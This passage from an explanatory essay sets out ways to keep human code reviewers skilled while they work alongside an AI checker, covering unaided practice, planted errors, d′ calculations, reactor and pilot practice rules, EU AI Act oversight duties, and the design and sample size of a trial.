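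The message roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full answer. It also multiplied their odds of solving a problem on the later unaided test by 1.51, which would raise a 60 percent chance to 69 percent. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. The participants were practicing school mathematics, so the result may not carry over to experts. Still, a company could try the approach cheaply by telling reviewers how often they open the checker's report before reading the code.

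### Regular work without the AI

The most direct way to maintain a skill is to use it. The studies of pilots described earlier support this, since recent flying predicted manual skill better than total experience did, but the evidence is only correlational. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. A company that only encourages reviewers to work without AI might likewise not know how often they do.

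A reviewer can work unaided without exposing users to more faults if the company runs the checker after she has committed to her verdict and before the software goes out. Telling her straight away what the checker found also gives her some of the feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks.

It is unclear how much unaided work is enough. If AI caused the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, it did so even though they were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Unaided work may help more if reviewers know that someone will look at what they missed.

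Simulation lets people practice on rare or dangerous problems without waiting for them to occur. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and others, which found that medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. A code reviewer could practice on copies of past incidents. But she might become skilled only at the kinds of incident in the collection, so her company would have to keep adding new kinds.

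### Planting known errors

A company can also plant errors in otherwise sound work and record who finds them. Software engineers already plant faults in code to check whether their automated tests catch them. Planted errors also train reviewers, because the company knows the right answers and can tell reviewers immediately.

Planting faults also makes them less rare. The reviewer described earlier sees 2,400 changes a year, 24 of them with real faults. If the company planted one fault a week, she would meet 76 a year and would find out whether she had judged each of the 52 planted ones correctly. The bursts of frequent targets in the visual-search experiments by Wolfe and others helped in a similar way, but they also raised false alarms, so the company should count how often she flags sound code.

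No study has tested whether planted errors preserve reviewers' skill over months of AI-assisted work. Programmers did fix more silent faults after seeing their results, but that is only indirect evidence that planted errors would preserve skill.

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If a company always changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", its reviewers will learn to look for that. The planted errors should match the kinds the company most needs to catch, and some should be ones its checker misses. Those can show whether a reviewer questions a mistaken approval when the checker is on, and whether she can find the same kinds of error alone when it is off.

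Such tests can also show whether reviewers are using the checker well. In Gan and Gan's medium example, reviewers have a d′ squared of 2.71 without the checker, and the checker alone has 6.25. Together they should reach 8.96, a d′ of 2.99, which means catching 91 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If a test finds that they reach only 6.25 together, which means catching 80 percent at the same false-alarm rate, the reviewers are adding nothing to the checker, perhaps because they defer to it or detect only what it detects. The comparison works best if the checker gives a graded score, since a pass or fail discards some of its evidence.

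The company should also keep scoring the checker on new cases from current work. If its d′ falls, the checker has begun to fail, even if no one has announced an outage, so the reviewers' own skill already matters more.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots already have legal minimums for practice. A reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Each year, operators also take an operating test and practice certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

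Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules for people who check AI output: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The test is the most important part, because reviewers can spend their practice hours approving easy changes, and nobody knows how many hours a given level of detection requires. If a company wants its reviewers to catch 90 percent of a certain kind of fault with false alarms on 5 percent of sound changes, they need a d′ of about 2.9 (1.28 + 1.64). The company can start with a guess at the hours required and adjust it until reviewers reach that score.

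### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. An ordinary code checker would probably not count as high-risk. *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. *Article 26* requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

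Neither article defines how much competence is necessary, requires an unaided test or sets a minimum amount of practice. An organization could give its overseers good training before the system arrives and never find out whether they can still detect its errors two years later. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this, but the articles don't plainly forbid it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them that summer because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

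Organizations that provide or use AI systems already have a broader duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended law doesn't require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### A trial with expert reviewers

None of the evidence so far directly answers whether months of AI-assisted reviewing change what experts can find alone. Trattner's protocol for measuring the transfer effect could be adapted to do so. It randomly assigns people to four kinds of practice, which for code reviewers might look like this:

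| Group | Practice |
|---|---|
| Answer first | Reviews changes with the checker's verdict and explanation on screen |
| Judgment first | Sees the evidence, records a verdict, then sees the same answer and explanation |
| Practice without AI | Reviews comparable changes with the same documentation but no AI |
| No extra practice | Spends the same time on an unrelated task |

Everyone takes unaided tests before and after the practice, on changes they have never seen. Half the reviewers could get one set of changes first and the other set second, and the rest could get them in the opposite order, so that a harder second test doesn't look like a loss of skill. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before the later test, and adding longer delays for tools that professionals use repeatedly. For deskilling, a delay of several months would be more informative.

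Trattner also says that researchers should test a professional tool on the professionals who will use it, so the trial should recruit experienced reviewers rather than students. The tests should mix faulty and sound code without telling reviewers which is which. Some of the assistant's verdicts during practice should be wrong, so that researchers can see how reviewers cope with its mistakes. Researchers can also measure how much worse reviewers do without the tool by randomly switching it on and off in a short test after practice. But that test also gives reviewers practice, so researchers should leave some of them out of it.

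The fourth group is hard to arrange with experts, because its members will go on reviewing code at work. Gan and Gan propose a design that fits better with ordinary employment. A company introducing a checker gives it to its teams in random order and tests everyone with the checker off, before the rollout and repeatedly during it. Teams that already have the checker are compared with teams still waiting for it. The study of the Polish clinics lacked such a comparison.

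The comparison lasts only as long as some teams are still waiting for the checker, so a company that finishes its rollout in two months can't learn what happens after a year. Gan and Gan also propose giving extra training to some teams, chosen at random. If those teams kept their skill while others with the checker lost it, the company would know that the loss was real and that the training could prevent it.

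### How large the trial would have to be

Suppose reviewers who practice without AI later catch 75 percent of planted errors, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 65 percent among those who practiced with AI. By convention, they accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. Those choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the standard formula:

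n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.75 − 0.65)²

This comes to 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325 planted errors per group. If each reviewer judges 20 of them, 17 reviewers per group might seem enough.

It isn't, because the formula treats every judgment as independent. A careful reviewer will tend to catch most of her 20 errors and a careless one will tend to miss many, so 20 judgments by one person give researchers less information than single judgments by 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgments per person and r is how similar one person's judgments are to each other. If r is 0.1, which is only a guess, the multiplier is 2.9 and each group needs about 943 judgments, or 48 reviewers. If one in five drops out before the later test, the researchers have to recruit 60 per group, or 240 for all four.

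Giving each reviewer more planted errors does little to reduce the number of reviewers needed. With 100 errors each instead of 20, a group would still need 36. Taking each reviewer's score on the first test into account would lower these numbers. The trial still needs many different errors, because a result based on the same 20 might depend on something peculiar to them. Reviewers must also judge plenty of sound changes so that researchers can calculate d′.

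A trial must be much larger to show that AI-assisted practice does no harm. If both groups really catch 75 percent of planted errors, researchers need about 1,285 errors per group, before correcting for repeated judgments, to rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. That is about four times as many as they need to detect a ten-point fall. A trial that size would probably need more expert reviewers than most companies employ, so several companies might have to run it together.
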